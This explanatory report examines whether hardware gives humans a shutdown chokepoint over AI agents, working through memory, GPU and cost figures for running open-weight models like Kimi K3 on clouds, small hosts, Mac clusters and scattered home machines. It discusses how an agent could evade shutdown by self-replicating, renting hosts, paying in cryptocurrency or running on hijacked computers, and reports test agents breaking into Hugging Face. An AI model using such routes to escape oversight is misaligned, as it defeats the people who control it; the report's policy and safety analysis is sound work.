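# The cost and hardware of running capable AI models outside the major clouds

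## What a model needs in order to run, and why that might give humans control

AI models need physical hardware, and the most capable ones run on specialised chips in large data centres, most of which belong to a small number of companies. Some researchers in AI safety and policy think this gives humans a means of control, because the owners of the hardware could switch off an AI system that began to act against people's wishes. Critics point out that anyone can now download a strong model, shrink it and run it on a rented or home computer. How far the critics are right depends mainly on how much memory a model needs, how fast it runs on a given machine, and whether its work could earn more than it costs to run.

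### Weights, tokens and inference

The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, large sets of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds the network huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model without repeating the training.

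Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the computer reads weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. An ordinary processor can do this slowly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, do it much faster if the weights are in the fast memory attached to the chip. That memory is usually the first thing to run out. If the weights do not fit, the operator must spread them over several GPUs or keep some in slower memory and wait longer for each token.

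Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes their speed depend less on their size. Much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Only the weights used for that token, called the active parameters, take part in the arithmetic, so the model does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. All the weights still have to stay in memory, though, because the next token may need different experts.

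### Closed models, open weights and agents

The developer decides who may hold the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps them on its own machines or a partner's and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A developer cannot undo such a release. Websites can delete their copies, as Bengio and colleagues note, but nobody can delete the ones people have already stored. Closed weights could be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

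An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it a goal, carries out the action specified in its output (such as a web search or a computer command), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Answering a chatbot question may take one call, while fixing a fault in a large program may take hundreds, and the record of earlier steps that the model has to process keeps growing. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which adds more tokens. An agent therefore uses far more computing power for a job than a chatbot uses for a reply.

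*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a set of experiments on whether agents would copy themselves, distinguishes agents that call a closed model through an API from agents that run their own open-weight model. An agent that uses an API is only a program and its settings, so a copy can start quickly, but all its copies stop working if the provider closes the account. To copy itself, an agent that runs its own model has to move the entire weights file to another machine with enough GPUs.

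### The chokepoint argument

People who regard hardware as a compute chokepoint, a place where a few parties can deny an AI system the computing it needs, rely on four premises:

1. An agent needs hardware. It can act only while some computer runs its model.
2. Capable models need scarce hardware. A model good enough to keep itself going will not fit on ordinary computers.
3. Few parties control that hardware.
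4. Those parties would notice an agent that was running without human authority, and would refuse to serve it.

If all four hold, an agent outside human control could neither last long nor grow.

The argument that hardware gives humans control comes from work on how governments might regulate AI developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named four features that make computing easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, owners can keep people away from physical hardware, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. These features are clearest in training, which fills a huge cluster. Each open-weight agent in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* had only four data-centre GPUs, so one agent is much harder to spot than a training run. Thousands of agents would be easier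 to spot, so the argument is stronger for stopping agents from multiplying than for stopping one from surviving.

Almost everyone agrees that an agent needs hardware. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay prompted by the incident, points out that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's machines, so someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says this is difficult in practice because powerful systems run across many computers at once, with "no single plug to pull".

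Hardware is also concentrated, at least among the largest machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. These estimates cover big installations and are broken down by country, not by owner. They leave out the graphics cards in homes and small offices, which matter a good deal if a capable model can run on them.

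It is less certain that the owners would notice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators. The companies would verify their customers' identities, keep records of heavy use and cut off anyone who broke the rules, and they might even disable an AI system that behaved like a computer worm. They already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that a company could probably use this information to tell training from inference and work out how much computing a job had used, but would need access to the customer's code and data to learn much more. So a cloud company might see that a customer was running a model and still not know whether a person was in charge of it. It also has much less reason to investigate a customer who pays than to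 drop one who doesn't. The proposal built on a US executive order that called for identity checks on foreign customers, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as revoked.

### The counter-argument

Critics of the chokepoint argument mostly attack the premises that capable models need scarce hardware and that few parties control it. Once a model's weights are open, its developer can no longer refuse to let people run it. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which may reduce its quality but lets it fit in the memory of more machines. Falling prices let more people afford the necessary computing. Gomes describes the combined effect, which is that people run quantized models on consumer hardware, away from the cloud and the monitoring it makes possible.

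According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less. The measures behind that finding include exam-style questions and users' votes on rival answers, neither of which shows whether a model can finish a long task. Epoch AI also found that the price of a token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But this is the price that providers charge, and a customer who buys cheap tokens from a large provider still depends on that provider. Gomes makes the same point about countries that buy AI from abroad.

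Most of regulators' tools work through companies. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of trained models and found that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. According to Ansari, they work only if the party running the model cooperates, and those that depend on a platform become less effective when people run open-weight models on their own hardware.

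How much control hardware gives humans depends largely on how capable an agent would have to be to keep itself running. A model a year behind the frontier might write good software and still fail to do this while people with newer models tried to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats chips as a convenient point of control, warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing that dangerous AI requires, so regulators would have more hardware to watch over time.

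Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, dispute both the premises and the conclusion. They describe an agent that earns money and pays for its own computing. While the agent runs in one place, its host can easily shut it down, however much money the agent has. But if it can rent new machines and start copies of itself faster than others can take them down, central control could affect how common such agents are but not rule them out. Qu and colleagues present this as possible by combining existing technologies, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Hyperdimensional also expects agents of this kind, but emphasises that money limits them on any host, because somebody has to pay for the computing each additional copy needs.

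### Four ways to run a model

Whether anyone can stop an agent depends on who holds its weights and who owns the machine.

| Way of running the model | Who holds the weights | Who owns the machine | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens through an API | The provider | The provider or its cloud supplier | The provider, or a government acting through it |
| Renting GPUs from a large cloud | The customer | A large cloud company | The cloud company, or a government acting through it |
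| Renting GPUs from a small host | The customer | A small firm or an individual | The host, the marketplace that lists it, or local authorities |
| Owning the machine | The owner | The owner | Anyone with physical access, including police; power and internet suppliers |

Access to a model through an API can end abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned at the end of the month. According to Lawfare, the US defence contractor Palantir responded by urging its customers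 to adopt open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Several companies may sell API access to the same open-weight model, so a customer who loses one supplier can try another.

A customer who rents GPUs from a large cloud loads the weights and runs the model without the developer's involvement. If the cloud company closes the account, the customer loses the machine but can start again with a different company, using a copy of the weights saved elsewhere. The customer would have to find available GPUs, pay for them and pass any identity checks the new company requires.

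Small hosts can end a rental as easily as the major clouds can, but there are many of them, in many countries, so one host's refusal doesn't rule out the others. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work would move to places with looser oversight unless governments acted together. Some cloud services accept cryptocurrency, which makes payment less of a barrier. Qu and colleagues note that a program can hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank account in a person's name.

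If a model runs on an owned machine, no supplier of computing can refuse it service. But an AI agent cannot own a machine in the usual sense, because the law does not treat software as a person. The computer also has to stand in somebody's house or office, so the agent depends on a human who keeps the machine running, knowingly or not. A 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would extend control to owned machines through AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. The plan would require the countries with access to such chips to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones, and chips without it would still work.

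### Can it run, can it run fast enough, and can it pay its way?

Whether a model can run at all depends mainly on memory. A model too big for the GPU's memory will often still produce output if the operator keeps part of it in slower storage. People who say a powerful model runs on a home computer may therefore be answering a different question from people who say it needs a data centre.

A model that can run may still be too slow to do useful work. If an agent has to write a million tokens to finish a job, the writing alone takes more than eleven days at one token per second, but less than six hours at fifty tokens per second. Somebody experimenting at home might accept the slower speed, but a paying client probably would not.

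Running a model also takes money. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an online essay, assumes that a GPU costs a dollar an hour, so the test is whether an AI could earn that much continuously and without help. More precisely, its expected income has to cover all its spending, including money wasted on failed attempts. This test applies only to an agent that has to support itself. A person, company or government that wants an agent to run can pay its bills at a loss, and an agent running on stolen computing power has no rent to pay.

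A machine can meet one of these requirements and still fail another. A home computer with plenty of ordinary memory may hold a large model but run it too slowly to be useful, while a rented server may run it quickly but cost more than the work brings in. An API can be both fast and cheap because the provider shares its hardware among many customers, but the provider can close the agent's account.

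## How much memory a model takes and how many machines that means

A running model needs memory mainly for its weights and its context cache, the working record of the text it has read so far. The weights take up a fixed amount of space, but the cache usually grows with every token. Anyone who knows the model's design can calculate both and use the total to work out how many GPUs the model needs to run at full speed.

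### Memory for the weights

A byte is eight bits, so the formula for the weights is:

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Developers have usually stored weights at 16 bits each. At 16 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 32 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 billion bytes, or 64 GB. The largest gaming cards have 32 GB, so the model would fill two of them and leave no room for anything else. At 4 bits, the same calculation gives 16 GB, though the model takes about 16 to 18 GB in practice. The extra memory comes from parts that the quantization software leaves at higher precision and from scale factors, shared multipliers that turn the 4-bit numbers back into approximations of the original weights. The 4-bit model fits on one gaming card with 24 or 32 GB, with some loss of quality.

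### Memory for the context

A language model produces each new token by drawing on earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. The network consists of dozens of layers, and every token passes through all of them in turn. In an ordinary attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token. Later tokens use the first list, the key, to judge whether this token is relevant to them, and they take information from the second, the value. Recomputing these lists for every new token would waste a great deal of work, so the software keeps them in the context cache. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, which gives this formula:

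*cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens*

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each of them contains.

A common design for a 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, eight key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes of memory, about a quarter of a megabyte, so a text of 32,000 tokens needs about 8.4 GB. With the 4-bit weights, the total is roughly 25 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card but fits on a 32 GB one.

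Agents often work with much longer texts. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent in which the model received a median of 142,000 tokens per step. With the 32-billion-parameter model above, the cache for that much text would take about 37 GB, twice as much as the weights. So a gaming card can hold a useful model and still have too little memory for a long agent session, unless the operator also stores the cache at lower precision or has the agent discard or summarise old text.

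### How newer designs shrink the cache

Designers can shrink the cache by reducing any term in the formula. Early models had a separate key and value for every attention head. In most later models, several heads share a key and a value, which is why the example has only eight key-value heads. With 64, its cache would be eight times as large.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces memory use further by storing one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all the heads. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that list has 512 numbers, compared with the 2,048 that eight ordinary key-value heads of size 128 would need.

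K3 also has layers whose memory doesn't grow. They use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses KDA, describes the method step by step. A KDA layer keeps a table of fixed size. For each new token, it looks up the table's current value for the token's key, compares this with the new value and writes the difference into the table. Older information gradually fades. Because a fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long text, K3 also has one MLA layer for about every three KDA layers. The MLA layers can still look back at any earlier token.

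Only 24 of K3's 93 layers therefore have a cache that grows. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts this cache at 22.9 GiB (about 25 GB) per million tokens at 16 bits. That is roughly a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B needs, although K3 has forty times as many parameters. The GPU maker AMD (2026) estimated 14.5 GB for slightly more than a million tokens at 8 bits. By AMD's figures, the fixed tables of all 69 KDA layers add less than half a gigabyte. If all 93 layers used ordinary attention with eight key-value heads of size 128, the 8-bit cache would take about 200 GB.

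For agents, the saving is smaller than these figures. An agent's software sends the model the whole growing record at each step, so the server reuses what it saved last time instead of processing everything again. An ordinary cache makes this easy because it keeps a separate entry for every token. But a KDA layer overwrites its table, so the server has to save copies of the table, for example one every 32,000 tokens and one at the end of each prompt. Memory use then grows with the length of the text, as SemiAnalysis points out. At the precision AMD assumes, copies every 32,000 tokens would add about 14 GB over a million tokens, roughly doubling the cache.

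### How many GPUs Kimi K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. By the formula, they take 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Only 104 billion of them are active for any one token, but the GPUs have to hold them all.

Moonshot AI released the model at 4 bits, but the file is 1.56 TB, larger than 4 bits per weight would make it. AMD's breakdown of the file shows why. The experts take 1,446 GB because their number format adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The rest of the network, about 2% of the parameters, stays at 16 bits and takes 114 GB.

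That difference determines whether the model fits on one common type of server. Nvidia's B200 GPU has 192 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 GB. If the weights took 1.4 TB, the server would have more than 100 GB left for the cache. The real file is about 25 GB too big for the server, even without a cache. SemiAnalysis had to spread the model over two such servers. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, also gives 16 B200s as the minimum.

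K3 fits on a server with eight 288 GB GPUs, which AMD tested using its MI355X. Each GPU holds about 205 GB of weights, a little more than an eighth of the file, because the software copies some of the smaller parts to every GPU. AMD's test limited texts to about 16,000 tokens and had the model answer 1,319 school maths problems to check that it worked. By calculation, one conversation of a million tokens would add about 15 GB per GPU, bringing the total to 71% of the memory. Nvidia's B300 also has 288 GB, and vLLM reports that the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of them.

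The table shows how many GPUs it would take just to hold the 1.56 TB of weights, and how many complete machines that means.

| Type of GPU | Memory per GPU | GPUs needed for the weights | Complete machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gaming card | 32 GB | 49 | 13 desktops with four cards each |
| Older data-centre GPU (such as the H100) | 80 GB | 20 | 3 servers of eight |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 2 servers of eight |
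| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 2 servers of eight |
| B300 or MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 1 server of eight |

These are lower limits because the GPUs must also hold the cache, temporary results and copied weights, and because some ways of splitting a model work only with certain numbers of GPUs. vLLM lists two H200 servers as a tested configuration for K3, so the model doesn't require the newest chips.

The figures also hold for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with further training. According to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, the K3.1 Pro file is also 1.56 TB and the model runs on one server with eight B300s.

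An agent that moved to a new server would need about three and a half hours to copy this file at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, and about 20 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

When several GPUs share a model, they have to exchange data for every token. How much they exchange, and how often, depends on how the operator divides the model.

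Splitting by layer (pipeline parallelism) needs the least communication. The first GPU holds the first group of layers, the second holds the next group, and so on, and each GPU passes its result to the next. In K3, the result for one token is a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB at 16 bits each. K3's layers can also use the saved results of up to eight earlier blocks of layers, so those may have to be sent too, for a total of at most about 130 KB per token between one GPU and the next. The disadvantage is that only one GPU at a time can work on a user's answer, so extra GPUs add memory but don't make the answer arrive sooner.

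Splitting within layers (tensor parallelism) makes a single answer faster because every GPU holds a slice of every layer and all of them work on the same token at once. Each GPU produces only part of the result, so they must add their parts together before continuing, typically twice per layer. With 93 layers, that means about 186 exchanges per token. In MLA, all the heads share one compressed list, so the software can't divide it by head. In AMD's set-up, each of the eight GPUs therefore keeps its own copy of the growing cache. Newer vLLM configurations avoid this by dividing the cache by token.

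Mixture-of-experts models can be split by expert (expert parallelism), with each GPU holding some of the experts in full. When the router picks experts for a token, the software sends the token's data to the GPUs that hold them and collects the results. K3 uses 16 experts per token in almost every layer, so the data may have to go to many GPUs at once in each of those layers. To limit the traffic, K3 compresses the token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it. SemiAnalysis calculates that this lets K3 use 16 experts with no more traffic than the previous Kimi generation needed for eight.

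Operators often combine these methods to suit their hardware. On its two B200 servers, SemiAnalysis split each layer among the eight GPUs in a server and put different layers on each server. Each GPU in a B200 server can send roughly 900 GB per second to the others, while a typical network connection between servers carries about 50 GB per second per GPU, so it makes sense to keep the frequent exchanges within one server.

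Delay matters as much as capacity. In vLLM's test on 16 GPUs joined by fast links, K3 generated 118 tokens per second for one user, or one every 8.5 milliseconds. If 186 exchanges per token each took 0.1 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would take about 19 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the whole token took in the test.

### The recommended deployment and the bare minimum

Moonshot AI's announcement post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators". An accelerator is a GPU or similar chip, and a supernode is a large group of them with links about as fast as those inside a single server. Moonshot AI says it recommends this for efficiency. Eight suitable GPUs can run K3, although people sometimes cite 64 as a requirement.

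When a model's experts are split across 64 GPUs, each GPU holds 14 of the 896 experts in each layer, or about 23 GB of expert weights. When eight GPUs share the model, each holds about 181 GB. For a company that serves thousands of customers, the larger group has much more room for users' caches and a lower cost per token, because each expert handles tokens from many users at a time.

Moonshot AI gave no power draw or price for such a system. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, one example of a supernode, draws roughly 130 kW, about as much as a hundred average American homes. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kW. Analysts in 2025 estimated the rack's price at around $3 million to $4 million.

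A single server is enough for a few agents. SemiAnalysis found that a B300 server has room for about 3.25 million tokens of cache after loading the weights. When the firm replayed its recorded coding sessions, total output rose with the number of simultaneous sessions up to about eight. Beyond that, the server kept deleting cached text that it soon needed again, and it could reuse less than 10% of the earlier text, although about 95% was reusable in principle. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, gives eight GPUs as the minimum and advises using several machines for "real production traffic".

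The hosting company Umans says in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it began serving K3 on the day of the release, using the public download and free software, without a partnership with Moonshot AI or advance information about the model. So a strong open-weight model needs expensive hardware, but one server of a kind that cloud companies rent out is enough.

### Linked desktop computers

Some desktop computers can hold far more of a model than a gaming card can. The processor and graphics hardware in Apple's Mac Studio share one pool of memory, and in 2025 buyers could order up to 512 GB of it. This memory is slower than a data-centre GPU's, but a few linked Mac Studios can hold models with a trillion parameters or more.

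The link between machines made a large difference in an early test. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, ran Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, at 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection. The speed rose to 25 tokens per second after Apple added remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory without going through the usual network software and cuts the delay by 99%. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a similar result from hardware tester Jeff Geerling, who ran a version of K2 at about 28 tokens per second on four Macs with 1.5 TB of memory between them. The cluster used less than 500 watts, too little to make a household's electricity use stand out.

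K3 is almost three times as large as K2, and it runs more slowly. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, describes a cluster of Mac Studios that generated 14.7 tokens per second with K3 and processed input at about 238 tokens per second. Each machine cost around $16,000. If each had 512 GB of memory, holding the full model file would take four, at a total cost of about $64,000.

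For an agent, reading speed may be the bigger limit. At 238 tokens per second, the cluster would need about ten minutes to read the 142,000 tokens of a typical step in SemiAnalysis' recordings. A saved cache avoids most of that work, but only while the earlier text stays the same. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service took about 15 minutes for the same request. The cloud service used different models, so the gap isn't entirely due to hardware.

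Heavier quantization reduces the number of machines needed to run a model. Unsloth, which publishes quantized versions of open models, offers K3 as an 861 GB file at about 2 bits per weight and a 594 GB file at about 1 bit, both with a clear loss of accuracy. Unsloth says K3 can run on a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 GB, or on a DGX Station, a large workstation from Nvidia.

### Splitting a model across the internet

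If volunteers or hijacked computers in many places could run one model together, no single host could shut it down. When each computer holds a group of layers, the amount of data sent between them is manageable, since sending even 130 KB per token takes only a fraction of a second on a home connection. The main obstacle is delay, because each token has to pass through all the computers in turn, and the model can't start on the next token until it has finished the last one.

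Researchers showed in 2022 that a model can run, slowly, with its layers divided among volunteers' GPUs. Their system, Petals, generated about one token per second with BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters. They later reported up to six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

A model as large as K3 would be harder to run this way. If 49 people each contributed a 32 GB gaming card, and data took 30 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, a split by layer would add about 1.5 seconds of transit time to each token. A split within layers would add more than five seconds, since each token would need 186 exchanges. With four large Macs in four homes and a split by layer, the transit time falls to about an eighth of a second, so a few big machines suit this arrangement much better than many small ones.

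Speculative decoding can produce more tokens per trip. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. vLLM measured about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass with K3 on coding and similar tasks. At that rate, the 49 gaming cards could generate at most about three tokens per second. They would also have to stay online. If one person switched off their computer, the model would lose a group of layers and their cache, and it could continue only if another computer had a copy of those layers and could rebuild the cache.

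An agent could therefore keep running on scattered home computers, but with a model of K3's size it would work very slowly. Smaller models need fewer computers, so they lose less time sending data between them.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't calculate whether the leading closed models would run on one server or need several, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly don't publish their models' sizes. A model's performance doesn't reveal its size either, since better data and more training can improve a model without adding parameters, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but those models may not be larger. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would learn its size from the file.

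## Shrinking a model by storing its numbers less precisely

Quantization saves memory by giving each weight fewer possible values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number can take 16, and a 2-bit number can take only four. The software rounds every weight to one of those values, so the model computes with slightly wrong numbers. How much worse its output gets depends on the number of bits, the rounding method and the task.

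### How the rounding works

The software divides the weights into small blocks. One simple method treats each block as follows:

1. Find the weight furthest from zero.
2. Divide its size by the largest whole number that the available bits can represent. The result is the block's scale.
3. Divide every weight by the scale, round to the nearest whole number and store that number.
4. Store the scale too. When the model runs, the GPU multiplies each stored number by the scale to get an approximation of the original weight.

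Suppose a block has six weights and the largest is 0.70. With 4 bits, the stored numbers run from −7 to 7 (one of the 16 codes goes unused), so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. With 2 bits, the only stored numbers are −1, 0 and 1, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 1 = 0.70.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.27 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
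| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.58 | −6 | −0.60 | −1 | −0.70 |

The average error is about 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.15 at 2 bits, roughly six times as large. A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all six inputs are 1, the sum is 0.26 with the original weights, 0.20 with the 4-bit weights and 0 with the 2-bit weights. Real models add up thousands of products at a time, so many of the errors cancel out, but some always remain.

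The scales also take up memory, so the weights in Kimi K3's experts, which are stored in a format called MXFP4, average 4.25 bits each. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has a scale for every 16 weights, compared with every 32 in MXFP4, and takes 4.5 bits per weight. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training quantized models, notes that MXFP4's larger blocks and coarser scales can make it harder to preserve quality.

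### Why outliers cause trouble

One extreme value can erase most of the information in its block. If the largest weight in the example were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1.0. Four of the other five weights would then round to 0, and −0.58 would round to −1.

Smaller blocks limit the damage but require more scales. Another remedy is to rotate the numbers before rounding, which means mixing them in a way the software can later reverse exactly. In the simplest case, the software replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by the square root of two. This turns 7.0 and 0.1 into about 5.0 and 4.9, so neither is an outlier. Mixing more numbers spreads the extreme value more thinly.

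Outliers are a particular problem in activations, the temporary results that a model computes for each token. An operator who only wants to save memory can quantize just the weights and leave activations at 16 bits, as most home users do. Quantizing both can also speed up the arithmetic. *ReQAT* (2026) trained models with both at 4 bits and found that rotation within MXFP4 blocks worked almost as well as leaving the worst-affected layers unquantized. Rotation was unnecessary with NVFP4 because its scales are finer.

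### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization starts from a finished model and needs little computing compared with training, so volunteers and small companies can publish quantized versions of a new model within days. The better methods first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights matter most. GPTQ, a common method, rounds the weights in stages and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset the errors. AWQ, another, rescales the weights that multiply the largest activations, so rounding distorts them less.

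Quantization-aware training rounds a model's weights during training so that the finished model still works well with rounded weights. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model, describes the method. At each step, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits, converts them back and runs the model with the result. It then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. This calculation ignores the rounding, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same and so appears to have no effect. The software applies the changes to a more precise copy of the weights. *InfiX-V1* rounds only the experts, which make up most of the model.

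Training a model to run at 4 bits can nearly eliminate the loss in accuracy, at least on short questions. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained this way, and Unsloth tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07%, against 67.15% at 16 bits, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.64%, against 71.5%. The model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained for 4 bits, describes the result as "lossless" and up to twice as fast.

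### Giving sensitive parts more bits

Uniform quantization uses the same number of bits throughout a model. Mixed precision uses more bits for the layers where rounding does the most harm and fewer for the rest. Most popular downloads use mixed precision, so their names can be misleading. According to prism-ml's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the model card for a heavily compressed model, a widely used "2-bit" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B averages 2.8 bits per weight, and a "4-bit" version 5.2.

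Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, describes software that divides a fixed total of bits among the parts of a model. It estimates how much rounding each part changes the model's predictions, then looks for the division that keeps the combined change smallest. In one test, the software had assigned 1 bit to 12 parts. Raising them to 2 bits brought the model's predictions 7.2% closer to the original's and added only 0.021 bits to the average weight. Kim therefore kept every layer at 2 bits or more. The part of the model that scores possible next tokens gets extra bits for the tokens the model is most likely to use.

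### Losses at 8 and 4 bits

Models lose very little performance at 8 bits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five quantization methods on five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using tasks with long inputs or long answers. Both 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7, and a simpler method that uses no calibration data by 6.9.

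Losses on long texts can be much larger than the averages. When models had to find facts in 128,000 tokens of text, the worst 4-bit method lowered average accuracy by as much as 23 points. Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on one such test with the simpler method, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, lost nothing. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English. These models date from 2024, and newer models and methods may do better, but a good average score doesn't guarantee that a particular 4-bit model can handle the long records an agent builds up.

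Tests of compressed models as agents have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues (2025) tested them on twelve kinds of agent task. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), they found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four older coding models 115 competition problems and let them run and revise their programs. None of the models became significantly less accurate at 4 bits. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 13.9% to about 11%, which could be chance. With scores this low, the test could easily miss a moderate loss.

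Rounding can also change how an agent reaches a similar score. In the same experiment, the smallest model with its original weights solved 17 problems on the first try and another 10 after running its code. With AWQ, it solved none on the first try and 25 after running its code, so its total was almost the same but it depended much more on being able to check its work.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a similar effect in customer service tasks. Each agent had to resolve a simulated customer's request by calling software tools, and failed if more than ten or so calls went wrong. The researchers ran 114 tasks four times for each model and precision. In the telecoms tasks, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within chance. But the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to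 38.3%.

Almost all these mistakes were ones the 16-bit model had already made, mostly attempts to use functions on the customer's phone that only the customer could operate. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding slightly changes the score of every possible next token, which matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding would therefore make the original model's occasional mistakes more common but rarely introduce new kinds.

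The agent usually recovered because the test allowed so many failed calls. When Jang and colleagues recounted the results, treating a task as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between 16-bit and 4-bit weights grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may not get ten chances, so 4-bit weights could hurt its performance more than the test scores suggest.

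Only two of the ten combinations of model and task type had significantly more errors at 4 bits, and in one of those the error rate was only 1.2%. Qwen3.6-27B almost never called the wrong tool at either precision. Prompting Gemma with a list of the available tools after each failed call removed most of its errors and raised its 4-bit score to 71.3%. No model got significantly worse at 8 bits.

### Losses at 3 and 2 bits

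Below 4 bits, short tests poorly predict how well an agent will work. Kim cites a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks, the same version solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. A DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, so small losses at each step can add up.

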